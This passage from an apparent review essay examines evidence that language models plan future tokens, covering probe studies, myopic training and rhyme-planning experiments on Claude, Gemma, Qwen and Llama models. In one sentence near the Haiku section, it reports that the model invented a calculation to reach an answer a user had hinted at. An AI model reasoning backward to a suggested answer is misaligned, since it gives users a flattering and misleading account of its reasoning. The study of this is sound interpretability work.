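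The 48% figure probably overstates what the activations contain. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token, so the text was more predictable than average. According to their equations, the second run also receives the original tokens between the transplanted activations and the token it has to predict. For example, it receives "New" before it has to predict "York", which a language model can often do without the transplanted activations. A better baseline would have been the same trained prompt with uninformative activations in place of the transplanted ones.

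Pal and colleagues rightly did not call any of this planning. If a network is about to write "New" because the answer is New York City, the rest of the name can probably be read from its activations even if it isn't planning ahead. Pal and colleagues did show that activations computed to predict one word can reveal several, and later researchers tried to read much more from such activations.

### Reading a whole response from the prompt

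Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, made the boldest claim based on probes. They trained probes on the activations at the end of a prompt to predict six properties of the answer:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem
- which animal would appear in the next sentence of a story
- which option the model would pick in a multiple-choice question after first explaining its reasoning
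- whether the answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether the model would judge a factual statement correctly

They tested four models of seven or eight billion parameters, each in a base version and an assistant version, and used greedy decoding throughout. Their probes had one hidden layer, so they could pick up patterns that a linear probe would miss. Hewitt and Liang had found that, on a grammar task, linear probes were about as accurate as probes with hidden layers but more selective.

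The researchers reported rank correlations for length and number of steps. A rank correlation is 1 when the probe puts all the answers in the right order and 0 when its order is unrelated to the true one. The table gives the range across the four models. The last column gives results for probes trained on one set of prompts and tested on another.

| Property | Version | Same set of prompts | New set of prompts |
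|---|---|---|---|
| Length | assistant | 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Length | base | 0.41 to 0.64 | 0.23 to 0.35 |
| Steps | assistant | 0.67 to 0.82 | 0.47 to 0.66 |
| Steps | base | 0.63 to 0.84 | 0.50 to 0.66 |

Probes for the other four properties beat random guessing. Within a model family, probes usually worked better on larger models, but this pattern did not hold between families. The probes also predicted an answer's length much better than the models did when asked to estimate it. Dong and colleagues took the results as strong evidence that models plan at least part of a response in advance.

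The correlations are high, but the prompt could account for much of them. A question's wording often indicates that it needs a long answer, and a hard maths problem usually takes more steps. Dong and colleagues compared their classification scores with random guessing rather than with a classifier that reads the prompt's text. The drop on new prompts suggests that part of what the probes learned was specific to one collection of questions.

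Their data also included answers cut off several tokens before the revealing word or the end, with the probe reading the activations at the cut. The remaining length of an answer is easier to predict when the answer is nearly finished, so mixing these cases with activations from the bare prompt could raise the probe's scores.

Dong and colleagues guarded against one shortcut. If a model answers yes-or-no questions in either French or English, a probe could predict "oui" just by detecting that the next token will be French. They therefore asked models to give an explanation before their choice, so that the first token wouldn't reveal the answer. However, the probe could still use the question to predict the answer.

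### The rebuttal

Hanna and Ameisen reran the animal experiment and then tested whether the model used the information the probe had read. They gave models the first sentence of each of 1,000 children's stories and asked for a second sentence introducing an animal. For each model, they kept the stories with one of the four most common animals, usually at least 600 stories, and trained a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt.

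On Llama-3-8B, which Dong and colleagues also used, the probe worked about as well as before. Its F1 score, which combines how many of its answers are right with how many cases it finds, was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first. Guessing among four equally common animals would score about 0.25.

Hanna and Ameisen then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. They copied the second prompt's activations at the last token, at every layer, into the run on the first prompt. If those activations determined the animal, the model would have written the second prompt's animal. It did so less than 10% of the time in every model tested. It switched to any different animal in under 30% of cases.

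This is good evidence that the probe had mostly found information the model did not use at that position. It does not prove that the model had no plan, because the patch left the rest of the prompt intact. The model could still attend to the first story, and a plan stored at an earlier token would have survived. Hanna and Ameisen note that the patch worked better on Llama-3-8B than on the other models.

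They have a second reason to doubt that there was a plan. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage where a girl and her father are polishing a car. Many animals are small and curious, so the words before "fox" don't seem to prepare for a fox in particular. An early representation of the fox would therefore meet at most the condition for forward planning.

Dong and colleagues do not appear to have replied. Their paper had already left open whether the representations influence what the model writes, and suggested interventions to test this. Leaving that question open fits poorly with their claim of strong evidence for planning, since the animal result could be accurate even if the model does not plan.

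### Why a network may not use what a probe can read

A probe can learn to use any pattern in the activations that correlates with the right answer. Suppose a story begins in a garden, and garden stories often lead to rabbits. The activations at the end of the prompt encode the garden, so a probe can learn to answer "rabbit". The model may not select the rabbit until ten words later, when it attends directly to the word "garden". In that case, the probe predicts the rabbit early and correctly from activations that encode the garden but not the rabbit.

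Information can also lie where later layers don't look. Suppose the probe reads the activations along a direction *v*, while the next layer depends on them only through a direction *u* at right angles to it. Adding any amount *c* of *v* then makes no difference to that layer:

$$u \cdot (h + c\,v) = u \cdot h + c\,(u \cdot v) = u \cdot h$$

The probe's answer would change while the model's output stayed the same.

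Hewitt and Liang warned that a probe's accuracy depends on what the probe itself can learn as well as on what the activations contain. Their control tasks address the probe's own contribution, but a selective probe can still read information the network doesn't use. Hanna and Ameisen cite Ravichander and colleagues (2021) for the finding that probes decode unused information. *Where's the Plan?* reports that probes could read the coming rhyme in three families of models, but that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, causally relied on that information.

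### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two explanations for why a model trained only to predict the next token might have activations that help predict later ones. In pre-caching, the network computes something at one position because it will help later, even if it is useless for the current prediction. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the network computes only what helps the current prediction, and this happens to help later too.

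Pre-caching is possible because of how training works. The loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the actual next token, is added up over all positions. Later positions use earlier activations through attention, so the loss at position *j* depends partly on what the network computed at an earlier position *i*. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at *j* and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as used at *i*, training follows the gradient

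$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The gradient shows how to change the weights to reduce the loss. Its terms with *j* greater than *i* push the weights toward computations at one position that reduce errors at later positions.

Wu and colleagues trained models without those terms, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read earlier activations, but training never adjusts a computation at one position to help another, so any benefit from those activations must come from breadcrumbs. The myopia gap, which is the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best ordinary one, therefore measures how much pre-caching helps.

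They first built a task where pre-caching should help a great deal. At each position *n*, a small two-layer network receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. It must output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

The network only has to copy the current number when the switch is off, but it has to add up the sines of the previous ten numbers when the switch is on. The easy method is to compute and store each sine when its number arrives, because a network that waits has to calculate all ten at once in a single layer.

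The ordinary networks learned to store the sines. Their errors, adjusted for how often the switch was on, ranged from 0.003 to 0.096, whereas the myopic networks' errors ranged from 0.97 to 1.26. A network that always answered zero would have an error of 1.26. The ordinary networks did well even when *p* was 0.01, where a stored sine has a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of never being needed.

Wu and colleagues also used a well-designed linear probe here. For these random numbers, $x$ and $\sin(10x)$ have almost no linear relationship, so the probe couldn't have computed the sine from the input on its own. The probe could read the sine of the current number after the first layer, but the sines of earlier numbers only after the second, as expected if the model uses the store-and-add method.

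In ordinary English, pre-caching mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Trained only for the next token, using the ordinary model's earlier activations | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

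Access to earlier positions improved the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model got 94% of that improvement from breadcrumbs alone. The third row shows how much worse the ordinary model predicts the next token because it also prepares for later ones. When a separate network handled that preparation and the model only had to predict the next token, its loss improved by only 0.02.

Wu and colleagues then measured the myopia gap in Pythia, a family of open models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with size from the 70-million-parameter model upwards, and they conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the largest. This evidence is weaker because they started from models that had already had ordinary training, since training the larger ones from scratch would have taken more data than they used. Some of the gap might reflect how hard it is for a large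 model to unlearn pre-caching. The passages were again only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for preparation that becomes useful much later.

The myopia gap also doesn't measure planning. A network can pre-cache without planning, as the sine network does when it stores values for a later calculation without representing any later output. When a model represents "accountant" in order to write "an", the representation helps with the next token, so myopic training could produce it. It would be a breadcrumb by Wu and colleagues' definition, yet it would meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning. A small myopia gap is therefore consistent with a lot of short-range planning, though it would be evidence against plans that affect nothing until many tokens later.

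### What researchers have added since

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) suggests a third explanation, circuit sharing. A network applies the same weights at every position, so a computation it learned because it helps in one place will also run where it does not help. A probe could then find a feature that has no use for the current prediction, although training never rewarded the network for preparing it there.

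To separate this from pre-caching, the paper splits the text at a chosen token and uses different weights before and after it. The second set can still use the activations that the first produced. Combining this with myopic training prevents anything after the split from influencing what the first set learns. Any feature that still appears before the split must come from predicting the tokens there.

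*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes an architecture meant to avoid the conflict between predicting the next token and preparing information for later ones. Only half of the computation builds the memory that later positions read. The paper reports that training signals from later tokens create a lasting state there, which the model relies on when it runs. This supports the view that networks can learn to prepare information for later use, but this network was built to encourage it.

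Researchers have also used probes to test whether a model's final answer can be read from its activations before it starts writing out its reasoning, and they have used mutual information to estimate how far ahead activations are informative. With these methods too, information can be readable without the model using it.

### What a positive or negative result justifies

If a probe beats a text-only classifier and a suitable control task on new prompts, the network has made information about its later output easy to read at that layer and position. An operator could use this information to estimate how long an answer will take, or to flag one that is likely to be wrong, even if the model has no plan and never uses the information. Researchers can also use the result to choose where to try patching or steering. But a probe's score cannot establish the causal effects that forward and backward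 planning require.

If a probe fails to read later words from a model's activations, the information may still be there. Pal and colleagues' linear probes got about half the score of their trained prompt on the same activations, so using only the linear probes would have underestimated what could be read there. The information may also be at another position, or the probe may have had too few examples. Failure on one target also doesn't show that the model lacks information about other targets. Hanna and Ameisen's animal probe scored below 0.5 on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3, but the same model uses a representation of "accountant" to choose "an".

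If a probe fails to find the later word, that result is more informative when the same kind of probe, with the same amount of data, can find something else that researchers know is there. The failure is then evidence that the network doesn't store the later word at that position in a form the probe can read. To rule out a plan altogether, researchers would have to search the other positions and allow for other forms of storage.

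## Did Claude 3.5 Haiku choose its rhymes before writing the line?

Claude 3.5 Haiku very probably chose its rhyme before writing the second line of the couplet about the carrot. Lindsey and colleagues found representations of "rabbit" and "habit" at the end of the first line. When they altered those representations, they changed both the last word of the second line and the wording that led up to it. The study provides much less evidence about how often Haiku plans its rhymes and how much of a finished line comes from the plan.

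### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers could not just look for a "rabbit" neuron. They got their features from a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network trained to imitate the model's multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method in detail.

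At each layer $\ell$, the transcoder receives the model's activations $x^\ell$ and computes a list of features:

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell)$$

The weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ determine which pattern each feature responds to, and JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its input passes a threshold. The transcoder then estimates the output of the MLP at that layer by adding up contributions from the active features there and at every earlier layer:

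$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training penalises the transcoder for the squared difference between this estimate and the MLP's real output, and for using many features at once. Only about 235 of the 30 million features for Haiku were active on an average token.

An attribution graph shows how the active features affect one another on a single prompt. To build one, the researchers keep the model's attention patterns fixed and add "error nodes", which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The direct effect of one feature on another is then a simple product,

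$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight connecting it to the target feature. If a feature for a certain rhyme has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 into a "rabbit" feature, it contributes 2 to that feature's input. A researcher can start from the word the model wrote, find the features that contributed most to it, and then find what contributed to those. The full graph is far too large to read, so a program removes about nine tenths of the nodes, at a cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

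The graph describes the transcoder's imitation of Haiku, so it provides only a hypothesis about Haiku itself. Lindsey and colleagues tested this hypothesis by changing the features' contributions in the real model. They finalized the features' labels and groups before measuring the effects, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the results.

### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

Haiku wrote the line under greedy decoding, and the researchers traced the graph back from its last word. An important part of the path ran through the newline token between the two lines, whereas improvisation would have left the choice of rhyme until the last word. Before the second line began, features active on "it" fed features for rhymes with that sound, and these fed features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then promoted "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line.

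The "rabbit" and "habit" features look much more like candidate rhymes than like a general association with the topic. The carrot in the first line could explain why "rabbit" was active, but "habit" has nothing to do with carrots, and both sets of features were active only at the line break.

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for the planned words and the rhyme sound and injected others in their place, which greatly changed the probability of the final word. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku ended the line with "habit". An early representation therefore helped cause the ending, as forward planning requires.

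The researchers also tested whether the position of the intervention mattered. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from another poem, trying one token position after another. This changed the final word only at the line break. This is a useful control because an intervention that simply forced "green" into the text should have worked at other positions too.

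None of this shows that Haiku wrote towards its rhyme, so the researchers drew a second graph, tracing back from the word "like". The same "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku replaced this wording with words that led into "habit" instead. This is the study's best evidence for backward planning, since merely storing the ending would not be expected to change "like". That word comes three places before "rabbit", so the planning horizon was at least three words.

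In a further test, Haiku rewrote the entire second line under each intervention, and the structure of the line changed to reach the new ending. The researchers drew 500 samples per experiment to estimate how likely each final word was, enough to measure a probability of 50% to within about four percentage points. These estimates cover only this couplet, so they don't show whether the result holds for other poems.

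### Injecting a word into other poems

The researchers also injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If they tried each word once in every poem, that would be 35 of 50 lines, and the true rate is plausibly between 56% and 81%. Even 56% would be impressive, because the injected words generally didn't rhyme with the first line and Haiku would almost never have chosen them by itself.

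The sample lines are more mixed than the percentage suggests. One poem begins "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and Haiku's own second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, the line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Both "meadow" and "verdant" prepare for the ending, and none of the original line remains. With "rabbit" injected, it became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", which keeps the original opening but builds a sensible scene around the new word.

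Other lines just add the word at the end. A poem about a bot named Claude continued "who tried to be helpful and green" in one version and "Who loved to chat like a rabbit" in the other. Three of the four "green" examples end with an adjective followed by "and green", and three of the four "rabbit" examples end with a comparison using "like a". Haiku may have had a stock phrase that fits almost any word, and if so, it needed to prepare only the last few words of the line. These examples are good evidence of forward planning but weak evidence of backward planning. The 70% figure counts line endings, so it doesn't show how many lines Haiku restructured.

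One of the "rabbit" successes ends in "a timid hare". Either the researchers counted close synonyms or they put this line in the wrong group. The line at least suggests that the feature stands for the animal and not just a string of letters.

The injection test shows that Haiku can follow a plan that someone else has put at the line break, whether or not it would have made one there itself. When Lindsey and colleagues looked for plans that Haiku had made itself, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may have lacked features for some of the words, or that Haiku may not always plan. If features were missing, half is an underestimate, and we can't tell from the study how large an underestimate. There is therefore good evidence that Haiku sometimes plans its rhymes, but not that it does so in general.

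### Objections to the study

The most obvious objection is that the researchers selected their examples. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the paper presents the successes. They call these cases "undoubtedly a biased sample" and describe them as existence proofs, which is the right way to read them. Selection does little to weaken the claim that Haiku planned this couplet, because one good example is enough, but it makes the cases a poor basis for estimating how often Haiku plans.

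The selection probably didn't come from a wish to find planning, since the Anthropic team had expected improvisation. A team member later told a reader, who was shocked that anyone had doubted that models plan, that the team had not ruled out planning in general. They had considered several hypotheses, and this kind of planning had not looked like the best one.

A second objection concerns the strength of the interventions. Ameisen and colleagues write that setting a feature to zero is often not enough to change a model's output, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original value. When they inject a feature, they often use an activation well above its usual range. They describe their choice of strength as somewhat ad hoc. They also typically try several layers and use the one with the largest effect. They suspect they need strong interventions because their features capture only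 part of each mechanism.

Giving the "rabbit" feature a negative value does more than remove the plan, because it also pushes the model away from "rabbit". The experiments therefore show that these features can determine the line's ending, but not how much they contribute at their natural strength. Haiku might also have improvised to some extent. Lindsey and colleagues report that the model usually uses several mechanisms in parallel, and they found only that "important components" of the planning mechanism were at the line break.

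I would be more worried about the strong interventions if they had produced nonsense, or if they had worked equally well everywhere.

 Most of the sample lines are fluent, though, and the position test found an effect at the line break alone.

The transcoder also copies Haiku incompletely, with a reconstruction error of 21.7%, against about 11.5% for the best transcoder of a small 18-layer research model. Even in the small model, replacing the MLPs with the transcoder preserved the most likely next token only 50% of the time, on a test set that left out the easiest tokens. Ameisen and colleagues found that when they disturbed the small model and its replacement in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later but diverged over further layers. In a later review by several laboratories, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors add that error nodes are often so common that they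 prevent researchers from tracing important circuits.

This is a serious problem for a full account of how Haiku writes a couplet. It matters less for the main result, because the researchers intervened on Haiku itself and observed the words it wrote. With a poor transcoder, they would be more likely to miss a plan than to get Haiku to write a coherent line ending in "habit".

Haiku stored its candidate rhymes at the line break, and attention carried that information to the end of the second line. Because the graph treats attention patterns as fixed, it can show that the information arrived, but not why the model attended to the line break when a rhyme was due.

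Finally, the study covers only one model, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on it because Anthropic has not published its weights. Two months after the study, Anthropic released tools for making attribution graphs of open-weight models, with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Maar and colleagues, who regard the Haiku study as qualitative, have since tested rhyme planning on many open-weight models. The Haiku study also describes the model working backward outside poetry, by inventing a calculation to reach an answer that a user had hinted at.

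### The same couplet on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic has repeated part of the study on a later model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave the carrot couplet to Claude Opus 4.6 and used a different method to read its activations. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in ordinary English and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewarded descriptions that allowed accurate reconstruction. The trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

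At the line break, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending. It also contained invented lines of verse and other stray details, so the researchers look for repeated themes and do not trust every particular. To test the theme, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt activations from both versions, took the difference $\Delta$, and added it to the real activations $h$ at the line break with a strength $\alpha$:

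$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

When $\alpha$ was large enough, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended with a mouse "in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction of it may have been imperfect.

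This is good evidence of forward planning in a second Claude model, obtained without a transcoder. It adds little evidence of backward planning. In the example given, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", so only one word before the ending changed, and "like a" suits either animal.

Another difficulty is that Opus 4.6 may have represented "rabbit" at the line break because it remembered the couplet from training. Anthropic had published both lines in March 2025, and many people discussed them online. A remembered ending can still influence the words before it, but an unpublished couplet would have been a better test of whether the model found the rhyme itself.

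## Do open-weight models choose rhymes in advance too?

At least two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B, very probably select a rhyme sound before they write a couplet's second line. Most of the other open models tested seem to take the rhyme sound from the first line when they reach the rhyming word, and the evidence that they prepare for it earlier is much weaker. Outsiders can check these results because anyone can download an open-weight model and alter its activations.

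The published conclusions differ widely. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models with one billion parameters or more. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui found that only one of 14 models relies on a rhyme stored at the line break. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that the larger Qwen-3 models plan rhymes forward but not backward, while Nainani and colleagues concluded that Gemma-2-2B improvises. The measurements agree much better. The conclusions differ because the researchers disagree about what counts as a plan.

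### Changing the rhyme

Maar and colleagues ran the broadest experiment, on 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 32 billion parameters. They chose ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "king", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 of these to compute steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. To steer from rhyme family *A* to rhyme family *B*, they computed

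$$s_{A \to B} = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_A)$$

where $\bar{x}_A$ is the model's average activation, at one layer and one token position, over the training lines that end in family *A*. Adding the plain difference to a typical *A* line would move its activation to roughly the average for *B*. The factor of 1.5 makes up for errors in estimating the averages.

They added this vector at a single token near the end of the first line, then let the model write the second line. They generated 50 couplets from each of the 20 test lines, or 1,000 for every pair of rhymes. The steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered models produced the natural one, except for a few that were poor at rhyming even without steering. These rates are slightly inflated because the researchers used whichever layer and position worked best for each model and pair.

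Hanna and Ameisen got a similar result in Qwen-3 by steering with features. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for its rhyme by −3 and added features from another couplet's rhyme at seven times their original strength. The 8B and 14B models then wrote the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is fairly good given that the 14B model rhymes correctly only about 60% of the time without steering.

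### A cue or a plan?

In all 23 models, Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme by steering on the last word of the first line. This result alone doesn't show planning, because a model that improvises also needs that word to determine the rhyme. Suppose a line ends in "brick" and someone steers its last word towards "-ain". An improvising model could write most of the second line without regard to rhyme, then use the steered word when it reached the end and write "rain".

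Hanna and Ameisen count the rhyme features at the end of the first line as forward planning because they cause the model to produce that rhyme several tokens later. But every model that rhymes on purpose must carry the sound of the first line to the end of the second, so by this standard forward planning is hardly different from being able to rhyme. This is a serious objection to the evidence for forward planning. The causal definition works better when the model represents the target itself rather than an earlier word from which it will later work out the target.

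Researchers can get around the objection in two ways. They can alter the rhyme at the line break, since a newline has no sound and any rhyme it holds must have been put there by the network. They can also check whether the words before the rhyme prepare for it, since a model that improvised would write the same words whatever the cue.

### Steering at the line break

Ma and Rui tested the line break with activation patching. They wrote five pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in words with similar meanings but different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear", or "grief" and "pain". They patched activations from one prompt's run into the other's, with 20 attempts per pair. The table shows how often the model switched to the other prompt's rhyme when they patched one token's activations at every layer.

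| Model | Last word of first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

None of the other ten models switched in more than 7% of cases when the line break was altered. Gemma-3-27B followed the altered line break two times out of three, even though the first line still ended in its original word and the model could still attend to it. This is hard to explain if the model only looks back at that word when it needs a rhyme.

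Ma and Rui replaced one layer at a time and got the largest effect at layer 33 of 62, where the model switched rhymes at a rate of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.78). The interval is wide because there were only five pairs of prompts, and the rate ranged from 0.40 to 0.90 among them.

Altering the line break had almost no effect on the largest Qwen3 and Llama models, but probes alone would have suggested that many more models, including these, plan there. Ma and Rui measured how much more accurately a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break than at the first word of the second line. This advantage was clearly above zero in the largest model of each family, and in Gemma 3 it rose from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model.

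### How the rhyme gets there and back

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word of the first line works well in the early layers but stops working around layer 30, just as patching the line break starts to work. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. Around that layer, attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Patching the last word after that doesn't work because the rhyme has already been copied, and patching the line break earlier doesn't work because the heads will still copy the original rhyme into it.

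They traced most of the copying to five heads in layers 28 and 30. Three of these attend almost exclusively from the line break to the last word of the first line. Patching any single head had no measurable effect and patching the top three had almost none, but patching all five changed the rhyme in 46% of attempts.

Ma and Rui isolated the route through these heads with a stricter test. They changed only the last word's activations, recorded the five heads' resulting outputs at the line break, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. The model switched rhymes 57% of the time, about 90% of the rate they got by replacing everything at the line break in the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect. The 90% is a rough estimate because the test used only five pairs of prompts, but the contrast with random heads is clear.

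Maar and colleagues also steered at the line break, and found a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2, so the two studies agree on every model family they both tested. When Ma and Rui replaced patching with steering as a check, they saw a strong effect in Gemma-3-27B and none in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

Maar and colleagues studied how Gemma-2-9B retrieves the rhyme. Given the line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the model continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards "-ain" at the line break, it preferred "sun and rain" after "enduring". The researchers then removed the steering and replaced the outputs of just two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, with the outputs those heads had produced under steering.

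They measured the result by how much higher the model scored the first token of the steered ending than that of the original one. The difference was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with it, and 4.61 with only the two heads replaced. The heads therefore recovered

$$\frac{4.61 - (-2.6)}{5.48 - (-2.6)} = 0.89$$

or 89% of the effect. In the other three couplets they recovered 59%, 93% and 66%. In the last of these, the model still preferred its original ending, so the two heads were not always enough. The researchers also picked points in the line where steering made a large difference, which means these percentages may not be typical.

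Both heads attend to the last word of the first line as well as to the line break, so Gemma-2-9B does not rely on the line break alone for its rhyme. Gemma-3-27B can rhyme using either token. It still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues blocked attention to one of them, and failed only when they blocked both. Haiku may also have held the rhyme at more than the line break, since Anthropic's researchers did not analyse the last word of the first line.

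### A sound or a word?

Rhyme information at the line break could still be little more than a copy of the cue. When attention heads in Gemma-3-27B copy "-ight" from one token to the next, the model hasn't necessarily chosen a specific word such as "light" or "night".

The copy does seem to be used for rhyming. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found a feature that is active on words that rhyme with "night". It is also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second, when no rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama-3.1-8B is inactive at the line break, as we would expect from a model that cannot be steered there. When they used the Gemma feature to steer the model after a line ending in "weep", it produced the new rhyme in 832 of 1,000 attempts. In one of these, a line about dreams that vanish in the "darkest night" replaced "secrets they gently keep".

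To look for a specific word, they used a first line ending in "tight" and steered towards either "light" or "night" at the line break. Both words rhyme with "tight", so a copied sound could not explain a preference for one over the other. Steering changed the probability of a word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B.

This is the best evidence that an open model represents a particular rhyming word in advance, but it comes from one prompt. The vectors also came from a few lines chosen because they strongly suggested one of the two words. The vectors may therefore have pushed the model towards darkness or brightness as a topic, which then led it to the word. Haiku's separate features for "rabbit" and "habit" are clearer evidence of planning for particular words.

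### Do the earlier words prepare for the rhyme?

Maar and colleagues devised a regeneration test to measure backward planning. They take a second line that a model has written, remove its last word and the whole first line, and have the model supply a new last word. Nothing in the prompt now indicates that a rhyme is due, so if the new word belongs to the original rhyme family more often than chance, the wording of the line must favour that family. They estimate chance from how often words from the other rhyme families appear.

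All 23 models beat chance. Lines written under steering led back to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led back to the natural one. For example, Gemma-2-9B wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden", which clearly sets up "light", only when steered towards "-ight". Without steering, its line ended "where true joy will sing".

The subject of the couplet could explain some of this. A first line about the night may lead to a second line about stars, which makes "light" a likely ending whether or not the model is preparing a rhyme. The steered lines are better evidence, because their first lines were written for a different rhyme. The steering vector might still carry some meaning as well as sound, since words like "light" and "bright" have related meanings. Maar and colleagues reduced this risk by balancing the rhyming words in their training lines. A useful further control would be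 to have each model write an unrhymed second line and run the same test on it.

The regeneration test also can't show how early the preparation began. Since only the last word is missing, a line can pass because of the single word before it. A model that began preparing for the rhyme only two words from the end could do well.

Hanna and Ameisen used a different test and got a negative result. They removed the last word from the line Qwen-3 originally wrote and from the line it wrote when steered towards a new rhyme. They then had the model complete both lines while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the steered line to lead to that rhyme, it should have produced the rhyme more often when completing that line, but it did so equally often for both. Without steering, it completed the steered line with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

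Steering did change the words in the middle of the line, however. In the 8B and 14B models, steered lines diverged from the originals earlier than lines that differed only through random sampling. But the changed words didn't suit the new rhyme noticeably better, so a change in the intermediate words is not enough to establish backward planning.

The two tests can give different answers about the same model. Maar and colleagues removed every sign of the rhyme, so their test can detect a slight preference in the wording. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the steering in place, and with the rhyme already indicated, a slight preference may make no difference. But their steered models produced the new rhyme only about 40% of the time, so a line that prepared well for it could have raised that rate considerably. I therefore take their result as good evidence that Qwen-3 models of up to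 14 billion parameters prepare very little for their rhymes.

The mechanism that Hanna and Ameisen found in the larger Qwen-3 models supports this. These models start the second line with little sign of planning. Near the end of the line, features that represent being almost at the end of a line of poetry become active and make the model attend to the first line, which retrieves the rhyme sound. When the researchers strengthened these features early in the line, most of the models rhymed more than two words too soon, and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they weakened the features, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had always rhymed before.

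A small minority of couplets were exceptions. When Qwen-3 14B wrote "in the night", for example, a feature for "night" was sometimes active before the model reached that word. This looks like planning a word or two ahead, within a short phrase.

### The smallest models

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to the assistant version of Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They looked for a feature that promotes a later word. Suppressing the feature at an earlier position also had to remove that word from the text and change both the next word and at least one word after it. No feature met all these conditions. The features that promote "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word.

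The line also reads like improvisation, since "crunchy" suits a carrot but does nothing to prepare for "habit". However, this was a single prompt, and the criteria require a feature for a specific later word, so a model that planned only for the *sound* of the rhyme would fail them. Nainani and colleagues found features for speech sounds in the computation that led to "habit", so their criteria may be too strict to detect the kind of plan that Gemma-2-9B appears to make.

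Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tested this on the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In one four-line prompt, the third line ended in "about" and the fourth lacked only its last word. Jacopin suppressed the features for "-out" and injected a feature for "around" at each token position in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near zero except when the intervention was at the last position before the missing word, which raised it to 0.457.

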